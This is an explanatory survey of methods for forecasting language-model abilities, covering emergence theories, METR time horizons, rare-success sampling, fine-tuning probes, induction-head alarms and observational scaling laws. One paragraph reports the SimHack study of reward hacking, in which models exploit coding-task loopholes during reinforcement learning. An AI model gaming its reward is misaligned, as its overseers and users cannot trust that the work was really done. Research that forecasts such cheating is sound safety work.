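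With 10,000 basic skills, there are more than 400 trillion combinations of four, too many for the training text to contain all of them. A model that is competent at even a tenth of these combinations must be able to combine skills in ways that did not appear in its training text.

The theory predicts gradual improvement on a broad range of tasks, and Arora and Goyal consider "slow emergence" the more accurate term. But the theory applies only to random combinations of skills in text like the training text, so it can't predict how fast a model will improve in a particular subject, such as chemistry. The excess loss also can't be calculated from text alone, because someone has to judge how predictable each word would be to a person.

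*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) also treats skills as points in a network but predicts sharp changes. In this theory, a model can do a composite task if a chain of learned links connects every pair of skills the task requires. A random network consists of small fragments when its points have fewer than one link each on average, but a large share of the points suddenly join into one connected group when the average rises slightly above one. Whether a theory predicts gradual or sudden change therefore depends on how it defines success at combining skills.

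The quantization model, in which a network learns separate chunks of knowledge in order of how often they are useful, also allows sudden changes. Michaud and colleagues treat each chunk as either learned or not learned, and assume that the frequencies with which chunks are useful follow a power law. After n chunks, the loss is

L = a + b × n^(−α)

where a is the loss that remains when the model has learned everything, and b and α depend on the data.

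One test of this used an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. Each input contained a code for one subtask and a string of 100 bits, and the network had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd number of ones. The network learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency. The average loss over all 500 still fell along a smooth power law, so loss can fall smoothly even when the network learns hundreds of individual subtasks suddenly.

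Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of real text. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Their explanation is that predicting most tokens draws on several chunks, each of which helps a little.

The quantization model and the p^k formula lead to different forecasts for a task that needs every one of its parts. If a task needs the chunks ranked 10th, 200th and 5,000th in usefulness, a model can't do it until it has learned the 5,000th. In the simplest version of the theory, learning that chunk takes 25 times as many parameters as learning the 200th and, with the frequencies used in the artificial problem, about 90 times as much data. However finely the test awarded partial credit, it would show no progress on the 5,000th chunk until the model learned it.

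Controlled experiments have found both patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small networks to classify handwritten characters, and accuracy on single characters rose smoothly with network size. When a network had to classify several characters correctly to score a point, the same kind of improvement looked like a sudden new ability. The parts were separate and measurable, and p^k worked well. By contrast, *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that models gradually built up useful internal features while their performance stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task. Testing only the models' answers would not have revealed these features.

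### Do errors compound on long tasks?

A common argument that language models can't do long tasks also uses the p^k formula. The argument assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects one. Under these assumptions, a model that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps has a 0.99^1000 chance, or about 0.004%, of completing a 1,000-step task.

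A model that errs on an average of 1% of steps can still complete most 1,000-step tasks if its errors are concentrated in a few of them. If it makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten and errs on 10% of the steps in the tenth, it completes 90% of the tasks. Correcting mistakes also raises the completion rate. If a model errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 95% of its mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.05% and it completes about 61% of the tasks. Dependence between errors can lower the completion rate, because a model that misreads a file early on may base all its later work on the misreading.

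*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model would complete in half of its attempts. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works. To calculate it, METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs each model about eight times per task. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of human time.

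Counting each minute of human work as a step lets us compare horizons with the compounding argument. A constant error rate of 1% per minute would give a horizon of 69 minutes, close to the actual figure for early 2025. Horizons have since grown much longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives the figure for OpenAI's o3, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the figures for two Claude models, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent one.

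| Model | 50% time horizon | Constant error per minute that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in March 2025 | About 1 hour | 1.1% |
| o3 | 110 minutes | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 0.1% |
| Best public model in November 2026 | 27 hours | 0.04% |

The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about 7 months in METR's original data for 2019 to 2025. The numbers in the last column of the table can fall because models make fewer mistakes or because they repair more of them, and we can't tell which from the horizon alone. Either way, an argument that assumed language models have a fixed error rate would have been badly wrong within two years.

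Direct evidence also counts against a constant error rate per minute. With such a rate, a model that succeeds on 95% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of 30-minute tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

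Compounding errors still matter when a user needs high reliability. If errors did occur at a constant rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 9 hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes. A model also has to notice its mistakes before it can repair them, and GPT-6 Astra failed to notice its mistakes in Epoch's pilot experiment. Repair is easier when a program can check the answer.

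The horizons are uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because the test contained few tasks long enough to be difficult for it. In the version METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting at least 8 hours had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate is better established than any one horizon.

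### Using decomposition to make a forecast

Forecasters can use decomposition even for a task that no existing model can complete, which is an advantage over extending a benchmark curve. But they need the right list of parts, a success rate for each, and a model of how the parts interact.

A list of the skills a task requires can be wrong. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that success might require a network that reads text in both directions, or a different training objective. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later scored well above chance with neither change, using about eight times GPT-3's training compute. The steps can also change as methods improve. Asking models to write out their reasoning replaces one hard step with several easier ones. This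 began to help on mathematical word problems only at about 10²³ FLOP of training compute, so a decomposition based on smaller models would have left it out.

A forecast needs a separate success rate for each step, because an average can hide a step that usually fails. If nine steps succeed 99% of the time and the tenth only 10%, the average is 90% and p^k gives 35%, but the model completes the task just 9% of the time. A forecaster should focus on the worst step and test it on the model's own output from earlier steps, since a step that works on clean input may fail when that output contains a mistake. Predicting each rate for a larger model also involves the usual difficulties of extrapolating from small runs.

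Existing models can provide some information about how the steps interact if they complete the task at least occasionally. Suppose a current model succeeds on 90% of steps in a 10-step task and completes the task 50% of the time, rather than the 35% expected if the steps were independent. It performs as if the task had 6.6 independent steps, because 0.9^6.6 is about 0.5. If a planned model will succeed on 95% of steps, using 6.6 steps gives a forecast of 71%, compared with 60% for ten independent steps. The 71% forecast will still be too low if the planned model is also better at repairing its mistakes.

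## Detecting an ability before models visibly have it

When all the small models score at chance, their scores show no trend to extend, so a prediction from a curve fitted to them may be meaningless. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

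To get a usable trend, researchers measure very low success rates, fine-tune small models on the task, give them part of the solution, or look for changes inside their networks.

### Counting rare successes

A model that scores 0% may still succeed occasionally. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who samples 100 answers has only a 1% chance of seeing a success. The first success takes 10,000 attempts on average, but a tester needs about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Measuring the rate precisely takes far more attempts, because an estimate based on n successes has a typical relative error of about 1/√n.

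| True success rate | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success | Attempts to measure the rate to within about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, introduced a sampling method called PassUntil. For each question, the model keeps generating answers until r of them are correct, and the estimated success rate is

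r / K

where K is the number of attempts. They set r to 1 or 2 and stop at about 100,000 attempts, so easy questions cost little and hard ones get most of the computing time. Such a small r also makes the estimates too high on average, because a lucky early success counts heavily. With r = 1 and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the average estimate would be about 9 in 10,000. Setting r to 2 and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes this bias.

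Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and general text. They used the smaller models to forecast the success rate of the largest.

| Test | Training data | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | Code and general text | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Working out dates | Code and general text | 0.35% | 0.35% |
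| Naming a film from emoji | Code and general text | 0.31% | 0.26% |

An ordinary test would barely detect the last two abilities even in the largest model. But the forecasts extrapolated only from 1.5 billion parameters to 2.4 billion, or about 2.6 times the compute. Hu and colleagues say they made the forecasts before training the large model, though they published them together with the results.

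The method also revealed tasks that the usual scaling law underpredicts. On five of eight tasks that required following an unusual pattern in the prompt, success rates rose faster and faster relative to the law as models grew. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes in 100,000 attempts. The p^k argument can't explain the acceleration, because Hu and colleagues prove that if every step of a task follows the law, success on the whole task grows more slowly than the law predicts, since the hardest step limits it. They suggest that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one eventually accounts for most of the successes. A curve with two mechanisms fitted the data better, but it also has more adjustable numbers. If Hu and colleagues are right, even a perfect measurement of a model's current success rate could miss a mechanism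 that doesn't yet have much effect on it.

Rare successes are hard to detect on multiple-choice tests because models can also guess the right answer. If a model knows the answer to a four-option question once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise guesses, its score rises from 25% to 25.0075%. Detecting that difference would take more than 100 million attempts. Long tasks can be too expensive to repeat often enough to find rare successes. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a leading model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000, so 30,000 attempts would cost at least $90 million.

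Even an accurately measured success rate isn't enough to predict how fast further training will amplify a behaviour. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. They tried to predict when, during reinforcement learning, a model would exploit a loophole in at least half of its attempts at coding problems. Some models that cheated more often at the start took longer to reach that point, and changing the order of the problems or the learning rate could shift the timing considerably.

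They therefore built a simulator of how each batch of successes and failures changes later behaviour, and fitted it to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. On eight unseen training plans for a 4-billion-parameter model, the simulator's median error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each plan. The simulator can make this forecast before the large run starts, but it needs a detector for the particular form of cheating.

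### Fine-tuning as a probe

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability in a model that shows no sign of it when prompted. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this to forecast when larger models would have the ability without fine-tuning. They tested saved versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, at 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Before fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter versions stayed at or near chance, while the larger ones eventually improved. After fine-tuning on a benchmark, weaker models also began to improve, and with more fine-tuning data, the improvement began in even weaker models.

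Two formulas describe this shift:

accuracy = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

E = k × (log D)^α + C

B is the score at chance. The score stays at B until the pretraining loss falls to E, then rises in a straight line with slope A as the loss falls further. D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. The researchers fine-tuned the small models on different amounts of data and fitted both formulas to the results. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

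On MMLU, the first model that had the ability used 4.3 times as much compute as the strongest model in the earliest successful forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, but only 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, a later forecast based on somewhat stronger models failed, but the ones after it succeeded.

A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, a generous margin. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult coding benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored only 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they converted to a model with 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. By that conversion, an error of 0.1 in the loss would change the predicted model size by a factor of almost three. They couldn't check the forecast because the 70-billion-parameter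 model is the largest Llama 2.

It is unclear whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that would have happened anyway or exposes a skill the model already has. If the model already has the skill, a safety team would need to worry about the current model, since anyone who could fine-tune it could bring out the skill.

Random variation between training runs is another source of error. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes an experiment that reset the last attention layer and output layer of a small Qwen2.5 model to random values, then continued training on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. Across 80 repetitions, some models scored near 0% because they hadn't learned the answer format, and the rest scored at least 25%. A forecaster who fine-tuned the model only once could have concluded that it had the ability or that it lacked it, depending on the run.

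Repeated training runs can also provide an early sign, because a few may succeed at a model size where most still fail, as happened on addition. This is practical only with small models, which take little enough compute to train hundreds of times.

### Giving the model part of the solution

Hints can reveal a trend without changing the model. In the hinted scaling law, a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, so a small model with a large hint can be used to estimate how a large model would perform without one. Adding hinted scores from the same two models reduced the error of the Qwen2.5 forecast from 88 points to 3. In 17 of 19 comparisons, hinted forecasts of a family's largest model were more accurate than the ordinary curve.

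Some of this accuracy comes from errors that cancel. The forecasts average the results of two methods, the one with hidden words and one that shows only the beginning of the solution. When van Adrichem and colleagues extrapolated the Delphi models to more than ten times the compute, the first method's forecasts were much too low and the second's were much too high. These errors might not cancel on another task.

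Weak models may also be unable to use a hint. Delphi models below 10²² FLOP solved at most 12% of the problems even when given the whole solution except the final answer. Blending in a stronger model's predictions helped. The average error was 3.3 points when most of the small models had been trained three times, and 10.2 points with the original runs, which were mostly one of each size. Blending was counterproductive on Qwen2.5. The smaller models were less confident, so the stronger model's predictions overrode theirs more often, and the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones.

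*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents, which fix software by editing files and running tools over many steps. A pretrained model usually can't operate the tools, so it scores near zero however well it understands the code. The researchers replayed successful repairs by stronger agents and ran the tests after each change to find the first edit that made the tests pass. They then showed the pretrained model everything before that edit and measured the probability it gave to the edit.

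This probability ranked ten open models in almost the same order as their post-training scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The rank correlation was 0.964, where 1 means an identical order. For HumanEval it was −0.394, so models that were better at writing short functions tended to become worse agents. Three of the models kept the same order when the researchers gave them the same fine-tuning, which suggests that differences between developers' post-training methods don't explain the result.

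A developer could use the test to choose which pretrained model to put through expensive post-training. The test doesn't forecast the score of an untrained model, and it requires another agent that can already do the task. Hints on GSM8K require only a solution written by a person, so they could in principle work for an ability that no model has yet shown.

### Precursors inside the network

A network's internal structure can change before its answers do. The clearest example is grokking, the late switch from memorising examples to using a general method. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) studied networks learning modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Measurements of the networks' internals showed the general method forming gradually while accuracy on new sums was still low. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)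 points out that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions of the network. Someone watching the first network to learn a new skill therefore wouldn't know what to measure.

Researchers know what to measure for in-context copying. If a text contains the name "Marta Okafor" and later "Marta" again, a model with this ability predicts that "Okafor" will follow. This ability relies on attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the network uses when processing each new one. A previous-token head records at "Okafor" that "Marta" came before it. When "Marta" reappears, an induction head finds that record and raises the probability of "Okafor". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) linked the formation of these heads to an abrupt change early in training. After the change, models got worse at predicting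 a word that broke an earlier pattern.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether such heads cause the ability. They used Pythia models of five sizes, each trained from ten random starting points. On a simple repetition task, the probability of the right answer stayed very small and then jumped between two saved versions, so sampling more answers might have given little warning. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later version into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement. This is strong evidence that the earlier version lacked those patterns and needed them for the task, but the experiment requires a version that already has the ability.

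Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a formula that a developer can use before training:

updates until induction heads form = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of text passages the model processes in each update, and C is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference, and the formula's predictions closely matched the observed timing for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.986). However, the formula was fitted to known results, not tested on predictions registered in advance. The heads form only if the text repeats pairs of words often and reliably enough, so the developer also has to check the data.

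The formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the differences between runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language, changing only the random starting point. The networks learned to copy after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The previous-token head crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, which is about 15% of the training time before copying appeared. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps.

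Howe then registered a prediction that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on new runs. Copying appeared within that interval in all 10 runs that used wider networks and less repetitive data, and in 9 of 10 runs on a new artificial language. These samples are small, and a rule that worked only three-quarters of the time could still plausibly succeed in 10 of 10 runs. But Howe registered the predictions beforehand and scored them only once, so they are better evidence than most of the retrospective fits in this field.

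To test for false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not learn to copy, usually because their data contained no repetition. The alarm did not go off for these networks in the original language. Howe then designed a language in which remembering the previous token was useful even without copying. The simple alarm went off in all 10 runs that could not learn to copy, because the head had formed for a different purpose. A stricter rule, which Howe had also registered, required an early sign of copying in the network's output as well. It gave no false alarms in those runs and a median warning of 1,900 steps in the runs that did learn to copy.

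The fixed delay also failed when training settings changed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long. Howe instead predicted that copying would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and it did in all 5 runs of another registered test. The new rule is more robust but less precise. For an alarm at step 5,000, the predicted range is steps 5,550 to 6,800, compared with 5,825 to 6,125 under the original rule.

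Howe, the study's sole author, tested one ability in tiny models and registered the predictions in a public code repository, not an independent registry. Larger public models show the same order of events. After 1 billion tokens, OLMo 2 had the previous-token head but couldn't yet copy, though its next saved version, at 21 billion tokens, was far too late to test the timing. More importantly, the method can be used to forecast the ability only once training has begun. A developer could use an alarm to pause training or prepare a safety test, but would already have used most of the computing time leading up to the ability.

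### The need to name the ability

Each of these methods requires someone to name the ability first. PassUntil needs questions and a way to recognise a correct answer, fine-tuning needs examples of the task, and hinting needs solutions. An internal alarm also requires researchers to know which component forms before the ability does, which they don't know for most dangerous abilities.

A general alarm that detected any approaching change would avoid this requirement. Howe used networks that undergo grokking to test one family of signals that needed no labelled answers. One signal initially gave 34,200 steps of warning, far more than the alarms for copying. In a registered follow-up, however, it raised false alarms on networks that never learned the general method, and it turned out to have mostly detected changes the experimenter had made to the training.

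## Using existing models to predict the next one

Training a series of small models takes time and money, and a developer usually ends up with only a few points to fit a curve to. Companies and universities have already released hundreds of models, many with published scores on the same benchmarks. A forecaster can use patterns across these models to predict how another one will do.

Plotting existing models' benchmark scores against compute is a poor way to predict the next model's scores, because the models differ in more than size. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took more than four times as much compute to train as Llama 2 7B, but scores 31% on MMLU compared with Llama's 44%.

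### From a table of scores to a forecast

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* avoids this problem by replacing compute with a measure of ability. The researchers started with a table of scores on eight benchmarks for 77 pretrained models from 21 families (the three sizes of Llama 2 are one family). Because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, a standard statistical method called principal component analysis can compress the table into a few weighted sums of the scores that capture most of the differences between models.

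Three weighted sums of benchmark scores captured about 97% of the variation, and the first alone nearly 80%. The first gives every benchmark a positive weight, so it works as a measure of general ability. The second is high for models that are better at mathematics and code than at everyday language, and the third depends mostly on programming.

Within a family, these ability scores tend to follow a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

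ability score = θ × log₁₀(C) + ν

Each family has its own θ and ν. For general ability, with C in units of 10²¹ FLOP, θ is 0.52 and ν is −0.92 for Llama 2, while θ is 0.17 and ν is −0.42 for Pythia. Llama 2 7B took 84 units of compute to train, which gives a score of 0.08. Pythia would need about 870 units, roughly ten times as much, to reach the same score if its line continued that far.

The last step is an S-shaped curve from the three ability scores to the task of interest:

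accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the ability scores, and the other letters are numbers fitted to the task. The formula doesn't depend on the model family, so one fit can use every model. The researchers also convert the weighted sum into the compute that Llama 2's recipe would need to do equally well. For a task of unscrambling words, the fitted curve gives about 9% for a model equivalent to Llama 2 7B, 44% at ten times that compute, and 85% at a hundred times.

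### Tests on emergent tasks and agents

The researchers fitted the curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones, using four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They then added models, including Llama 3.1 405B, that were released after they had registered their formulas. The table converts their squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

| Task | Ability scores, original test models | Ability scores, later models included | Compute alone, later models included |
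|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 13 | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 11 | 10 | 35 |

Adding the later models hardly changed the errors, which is good evidence that the researchers had not simply tuned the formulas to the models they had. This check matters because the results depend heavily on how many ability scores the formula uses. On subtraction, the typical error was 60 points with one or two scores, 13 with three and 22 with four. The researchers chose three partly because it worked best across their tasks, but they did so before the later models appeared.

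They had also registered formulas for predicting performance on GSM8K. Including the later models raised the typical prediction error from about 3 points to 5 when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and from 7 to 8 when they wrote it out.

For agents, the researchers used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model has to take a series of actions. They held out the top 10% of models on each. The typical miss was 1.5 points on AgentBench, where the held-out models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, and 6 points for GPT-4 on AgentBoard. Those are impressive forecasts from much weaker models, though with so few test cases some of the accuracy could be luck. HumanEval had the largest weight in both formulas, so a model's ability to write short functions was the best single guide to how it would do as an agent. (Among the coding agents that Yu and colleagues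 studied, the relation was the reverse.)

The method failed on a task that involves writing words in the phonetic alphabet, where its predictions were typically off by about 31 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers call this a reasonable forecast of when the ability appears, which seems generous. They suggest that none of the eight benchmarks covers the skill. If an ability varies independently of the benchmarks in the table, adding more models to the table won't make it predictable.

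Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes a more basic criticism of the observational method. Size affects almost every score, so the "abilities" the method extracts largely reflect model size. The method also makes no allowance for errors in the benchmarks, so it fits their quirks too closely. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size affects abilities, abilities affect scores, and scores can include measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this model predicted withheld tasks more accurately than the observational method did.

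Trends within model families give this view some support. The second ability score falls with compute in Llama 2 and rises with it in Pythia, so more compute doesn't reliably raise it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* repeated the analysis on a larger collection of models and found that only the first score clearly rose with compute. Whether the scores mainly reflect ability or size may not matter for predicting the next model's result on a familiar kind of test. It matters more for an unfamiliar task, where the forecast depends on the scores measuring real skills.

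### What post-training can reach

To estimate the highest scores attainable after post-training, the same study uses about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and 2,400 that the researchers tested themselves. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, placed so that 98% of post-trained models fall below it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated ceiling is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

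To test whether the ceilings hold for later models, the researchers fitted them to the models from one period and counted how many models from the next period scored higher. If a ceiling is accurate, 2% of the newer models should score above it. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that, so at most about 4% of the newer models scored above the ceiling. These percentages count models, so they don't show by how many points the best ones exceeded it.

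Two details make the result less impressive. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat ceiling that ignored compute. The researchers also compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so these tests provide little evidence about a run larger than any before it.

For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on mathematics rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while the ceiling on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. For that amount of compute, the fit that ignores release dates gave a mathematics ceiling of 54%. A developer who relied on that figure would have badly underestimated what a small model could do with the latest methods.

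The two subjects probably differ because of what post-training adds. Pretrained models were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. A pretrained model's score therefore predicts its final knowledge fairly well but its final reasoning poorly.

A safety team wants to know what someone could get out of a model, so a ceiling is arguably more useful to the team than an average. But this ceiling leaves out the top 2% of models by design, and those may be the models the team is most worried about.

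### Choosing between training datasets

Often a developer only needs to know which of two datasets will produce the better model, not what the model will score. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well small training runs predict this. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three random seeds. For each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better at a small size also did better at 1 billion parameters, based on average performance across ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

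Comparing models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, or in roughly 240 of the 300 pairs. Guessing would get 150 right. Each of the smaller runs takes about 2% of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter run.

Magnusson and colleagues also ranked the datasets by extrapolated scores, fitting scaling laws to several model sizes with eight variants of the method behind model ladders. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. A ranking at one size goes wrong only when one dataset overtakes another between the small size and the large one, whereas extrapolation adds its own errors to every pair. An inaccurate forecast can also lead to the right choice. If two datasets would give 60% and 61%, forecasts of 50% and 51% are both 10 points too low but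 still rank the better dataset first.

Some of the mistakes also matter little. Scores from repeated 1-billion-parameter runs on the same data could have a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks, so several of the 300 pairs must be close to ties. The 80% figure counts a wrong choice between near-equals the same as a serious mistake.

The success rate depended heavily on the benchmark. Tiny models were enough to rank datasets for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag needed far more compute, and the BoolQ rankings were barely better than guessing until the target runs were under way. Replacing accuracy with the average probability of the right answer helped at small sizes. With this measure, 0.01% of the target's compute was enough to get more than 80% of the choices between datasets right on MMLU and HumanEval. HumanEval is too hard for small models to show any difference in accuracy. The new measure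 did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

The largest models in the study have 1 billion parameters, and all of them trained on 100 tokens per parameter. The study did not test whether a 1-billion-parameter run can be used to pick the right data for a model a hundred times larger, and very few organisations could afford to test that in the same way.

### Learned predictors and expert solutions

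Those training runs are public, so others have used them to build forecasting tools. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trained its forecasting network on 144 of them, each with a record of how accuracy changed on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts the rest. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. The network's result is better than this comparison suggests, because the researchers gave the curves, but not the network, the model's true later loss.

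Only about a tenth of the improvement came from using individual token probabilities. The rest came from replacing the fixed curve with a network that takes the model's earlier scores as input. The network also did better than the curves on 13 tasks held out of its training, and on models with up to 12 billion parameters, although it had trained only on models with 1 billion or fewer. The curves' error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones.

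The network also gives a range for each forecast. Ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%, so a developer can rely on them fairly well. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curves.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* looks for better inputs for these forecasts. A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to follow a good solution. The researchers therefore feed a model worked solutions from an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and record how well it predicts each token. One measure is how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five predictions. Combining different measures with different ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxies.

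The researchers ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks by fitting a combination of the proxies to four benchmarks and testing it on the other two. The combination's average rank correlation with the real scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text and 0.54 for a single proxy. Some models appeared in both the fitting and the test, which makes the test easier than ranking entirely new ones.

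On the 25 datasets, the best proxy ranked more than 85% of pairs correctly using models with 4 million parameters, which took about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. Benchmark accuracy needed more than a tenth of the target's compute to match that result. But this proxy was chosen from the 80 with the right answers already known, and the paper says that no single proxy works best everywhere.

The researchers also used the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter run to forecast its accuracy at step 1.4 million. The proxy's average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. On ARC-Easy, however, the forecast from loss was off by only 0.1 points and the proxy by 4.9.

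### New recipes, leaked tests and missing inputs

All these methods assume that the next model will resemble the existing ones in the ways that matter. Microsoft's Phi-2, which was trained partly on text written by other models, broke that assumption. It used about a quarter of the compute of Llama 2 7B but scored 58% on MMLU to Llama's 44%, and 49% on HumanEval to Llama's 13%. Nobody could have predicted those scores by extrapolating from the Llama 2 models. A new training objective can cause even larger prediction errors, as when developers began to reward models for long chains of reasoning. A ceiling on mathematics scores fitted before that change would now be out of date, and the researchers who estimated such ceilings say that a new kind of training recipe could raise them at any time.

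Contamination is harder to spot because it can make a method look more accurate. Suppose the strongest models have all seen leaked questions from both the input benchmarks and the target task. Their scores rise together, the curve fits well, and a held-out test on other contaminated models confirms it. The forecast then fails for a model whose developer removed the leaked questions from the training data. The observational method doesn't account for this. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites earlier work in which training on the test task made scores look more predictable, and also reports its own check for contamination. After controlling for scores on an older mathematics test, models released after the 2025 AIME problems came out did slightly better on those problems than earlier models. With 90 models, the difference could easily be due to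 chance, but the check can't rule out a modest leak either.

Most of the inputs come from a model that already exists, and this remains the most serious limitation for a developer. The observational curve can account for Phi-2's unusual training recipe only once Phi-2 has benchmark scores.

One way to get a forecast before training is to extrapolate from small runs. The developer trains a few small models with the planned recipe, uses them to fit the line relating compute to ability for that model family, and extends the line to the planned compute. This has all the usual problems of extrapolating from small runs, except that the developer can use other people's models to fit the curve from ability to task score.

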